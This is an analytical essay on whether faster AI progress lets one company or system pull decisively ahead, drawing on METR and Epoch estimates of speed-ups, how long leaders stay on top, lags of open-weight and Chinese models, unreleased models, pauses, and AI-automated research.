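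Faster progress at one company doesn't show that it is winning, because its rivals may have sped up too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the speedup falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. If Anthropic and a rival used to improve equally fast, and Anthropic now improves 1.9 times as fast as before and the rival 1.4 times, Anthropic would make half a year's more progress than the rival each year, measured at the old pace.

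METR suggests that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Neither explanation requires Anthropic's lead to be growing.

### How far ahead is the leader?

If one company were pulling ahead of its rivals, it should stay at the top of the index for longer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the opposite trend. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times by mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4, at just over three months.

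In some of those changes, a company's new model overtook its own older one. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led for seven weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it. Globaia counts only 12 changes of leader between companies.

A model's time at the top should also get shorter when everyone speeds up, even if nobody's advantage in ability changes. To allow for this, you can multiply the length of each stay by the pace of progress at the time. GPT-4's year at the top, when progress was 8 points a year, comes to 8 points, while a seven-week stay at 15 points a year comes to 2.

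Competing companies' scores are also close. In spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. OpenAI's 2.7-point lead over Google equaled about two months of progress, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than that lead.

In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business if the top model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%. But percentage differences on Epoch's index mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI's score was 2.7 points, or 1.7%, higher than Google's. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would still be 2.7 points, but it would be 4.8% in percentage terms. The gap in points, or the time rivals need to close it, is a safer measure.

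### How long do rivals take to catch up?

The best-studied lag is between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months, based on data from January 2023 to October 2025, and later found an average of four months for January to May 2026.

The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer figures of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, in October 2026, and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber lag of four to seven months for a model released in June 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The cyber lag measured by AISI has shrunk while the general lag measured by Epoch has grown slightly, so there is no clear trend.

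Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A lasting rise in this lag would suggest that the United States was pulling away, but it would not show that a single American company was.

All these lags depend on what counts as catching up. In its four-month estimate, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the closed model isn't significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. The six-month figure better fits the average gap in ability, which was 8 points, or a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year.

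These lags also measure how long ago the leader was at its rival's current level. The time lead that matters for dominance is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level, which nobody knows until the rival gets there.

After a sudden improvement, the measured lag between open and closed models can be very different from the time open models need to catch up. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared models in June 2026 using another index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, so the measured lag was 3.4 months. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and an open model might take much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

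### What if progress became ten times faster?

The gap in ability is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. The table shows what happens if progress speeds up tenfold.

| | Progress per year | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 15 points | 4 months | 5 points |
| Only progress speeds up | 150 points | 4 months | 50 points |
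| Catching up speeds up equally | 150 points | 12 days | 5 points |

A rival four months behind would trail the leader by 50 points, about as much as GPT-4 trails the latest frontier models (52 points, according to Globaia). A 50-point gap is also larger than the roughly 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

So the most useful thing to watch is whether lags shrink when progress speeds up.

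However, index points do not measure power. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the assumptions behind the scale. A 50-point lead might let the leader disable every rival, or the rivals might still be able to defend themselves. The essay adds that ratings like chess Elo scores have a clearer meaning because they predict who will win, but only in the kind of contest that produced them.

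Researchers could learn a lot about whether speed affects the number of dominant systems by having AI models of different ages attack and defend the same computer networks, and recording how often the newer model wins. If a model four months newer won 55% of the time at today's pace and 95% of the time after a speed-up, speed would help the attacker. If the defender held out equally often in both cases, a larger gap on the index would matter much less. This would test only cyberattacks, though, not the ability to build weapons or influence a government.

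### Did lags shrink after April 2024?

Epoch estimates that the pace of AI progress nearly doubled in April 2024. If rivals still took the same number of months to catch up after that, the gaps in ability should have nearly doubled too. If rivals sped up as much as progress did, the number of months they took to catch up should have fallen by about half.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives one example from each period. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model four months later, although it didn't fully match OpenAI's.

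The lag in these examples fell by more than half, and leaders stayed at the top for much less time. On this evidence, faster progress did not put the leader further ahead.

This is a weak test, because other things changed besides the pace. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it appeared, and rivals had to learn how to build something similar. They might have caught up just as quickly if progress had never sped up. DeepSeek may also have had an easier task than Meta, because a new training method can be cheaper to copy than a very large model.

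Open models are also a poor substitute for the second-best project. The two leading companies could both keep their models closed and be a week apart while open models are six months behind. The lag of open models also depends on which companies choose to release theirs. If Meta and the Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, the measured lag would grow even if no company had pulled away from its closest rival.

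The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic after October 2025 is, if anything, evidence in the other direction, because Epoch's estimate of the open-model lag rose from three months to four. But the three-month figure is an average over almost three years and the four-month figure covers only five months, so the difference might have nothing to do with the pace of progress.

### Unreleased models

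Public scores show when companies release their models, but a company's real lead depends on when it can start using them. Suppose a company releases a model two months before its rival releases an equally good one. If the company had used its model internally for four months before release, and the rival had used its own for only one, the company's real lead is five months. If those figures are swapped, the rival was a month ahead.

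Some models stay unreleased for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The July model was therefore still unreleased more than three months later, about twice as long as a typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index. So the public ranking may not show who is ahead.

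Outsiders can sometimes find indirect signs that a lab is using a model before its release. The daily AI spending of a typical OpenAI researcher rose from around $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that this was when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it for about a month before its release, but the spending could have risen for another reason.

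An unreleased model can hide its developer's lead, and can also widen it if the developer uses the model for AI research and rivals can't rent it. A shorter lag between the leader's public models and its rivals' might then be misleading, because the leader could be keeping its best models back for longer.

Companies may also become more secretive as progress speeds up. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If other companies do the same, methods will spread more slowly just as they become more valuable, which would strengthen the link between speed and a single winner.

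### Pauses

A company can use up its lead by pausing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. A month earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks.

If a company with a two-month lead stops all research for two weeks while its rival continues, it could lose about a quarter of its lead. A three-month pause could put it a month behind. The loss would be smaller if the rival relied on copying, since the rival would soon have less left to copy.

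A company that stops training gives up some of its real lead, but if it only delays a release, its public lead shrinks while its real lead may not, and it can still use the model for research. The short stays at the top in 2026 could therefore partly reflect caution about releasing models, as well as close competition.

A long pause by the leader would also show how much its rivals had depended on it. If they continued at full speed until they overtook it, they had mostly been making their own progress, but if they slowed down as they approached its level, they had been relying on its ideas. The result would be clear only if the leader stopped completely, its rivals continued, and outsiders knew about unreleased models on both sides.

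### How much AI research does AI do?

If AI does most AI research, a company with better AI can improve it faster, so even a small lead might grow. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

Other measures also suggest that AI is doing more of the work, but they vary widely. Zvi reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regards these polls as very weak evidence. Epoch AI looked at contributors to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and found that the share of working days on which they added code that would normally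 take a very large effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

People still direct most of the work. According to KSL, METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's public figures may also be out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

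The number of dominant systems depends less on the total amount of automation than on who benefits from it. If every company can rent AI that is almost as useful for research as the leader's, they may all speed up together. If most of the benefit comes from each company's newest internal model, the leader will probably pull away. Companies could test which is happening by measuring how much faster their researchers work with their best unreleased model than with the best model on sale.

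In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say that the most uncertain part of their model is how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms. They add that AI companies could release more data on this. If doubling AI's ability more than doubled the pace of research at every company, even a company whose lead in time stayed constant would pull much further ahead in ability.

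### Shares of computing power

A company that gains a larger share of the world's computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Total computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch. At that rate, a company has to double its computing power every seven months to keep its share.

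Suppose a company has 10% of all computing power and doubles its amount every six months, while everyone else takes seven. After five years, it has about 23%. Steady growth like this would support the idea that one system can come to dominate slowly, because the company would be gaining share without any increase in the pace of progress.

No good recent figures exist to update the AI Futures Project's estimates of each company's share. Even precise figures would reveal little about how efficiently each company uses its chips. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute suggests that better methods and research tools can change the race while shares stay the same.

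### Which results would settle the question?

No single measurement would be enough, but several results would make a link between speed and a single dominant system more or less likely.

| What to measure | Would support a link | Would count against a link |
|---|---|---|
| Lags after progress speeds up | Stay about the same in months, so gaps in ability grow | Shrink as much as progress speeds up, so gaps stay the same |
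| Lags after a slowdown | Stay about the same in months, so gaps in ability shrink | Get longer, so gaps stay the same |
| Source of faster AI research | Mostly each company's own unreleased AI | Mostly AI that anyone can rent |
| Spread of methods | Companies share less as progress speeds up | Copying, sales and theft speed up too |
| Contests between newer and older AIs | A larger gap in ability gives the newer AI many more wins | The size of the gap makes little difference |

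The last row would count against a link whichever side usually won, because the outcome would then be the same at any speed.

A lead might also grow for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress. One test, suggested by Sytsma's model for RAND, is whether wider use of a country's AI improves that AI faster than rivals can copy it. If it does, one economy could pull away even in a slow takeoff.

Speed and a larger lead might instead have a common cause, such as a single insight that makes one company's AI suddenly better. Researchers could test this by comparing periods when progress sped up for different reasons. If the leader's gap grows after a new insight but not after a large increase in the supply of chips, the kind of advance matters more than the speed. A slowdown caused by government limits on chips would also be a good test, since it should reduce the gap only if speed itself matters.

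Reasoning models are the best recent example of one kind of advance affecting the whole field. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause. Yet OpenAI's o1 led for only about three months, and DeepSeek had a similar kind of model within four months of o1-preview. The new idea seems to have sped up progress without giving one company a lasting lead. An idea that was harder to copy might have had a different effect.

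### Why one history is not enough

All of these comparisons come from one history, and nobody can rerun the years since 2023 at half the speed. Investment, government policy, the number of competitors and the methods for training AI all changed while progress sped up. With so few speed-ups to compare, almost any change in the lags has several possible explanations.

Close competition could also cause rapid progress, because companies that are only weeks apart may work faster for fear of losing. Fast periods would then tend to have many strong competitors, even if speed itself gave the leader an advantage.

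Comparing areas of AI would help a little. Progress in cyber capabilities, mathematics and robotics may speed up at different times, so researchers could check whether the lag in each area changes when progress there speeds up. But many of the same companies work in all three, often with the same general models, so the areas would not be independent experiments.

Today's lags may also be a poor guide to lags during a takeoff. Followers still learn through people who change jobs, read papers and test released products. Once AI does the research, followers might copy a new method within hours, or fail to understand it at all.

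Even the final outcome would provide only one data point. Suppose you think two theories are equally likely. Under the first, a fast takeoff has an 80% chance of leaving one dominant system, while under the second the chance is 50% at any speed. If a fast takeoff happens and one system dominates, your confidence in the first theory should rise only from 50% to about 62%.
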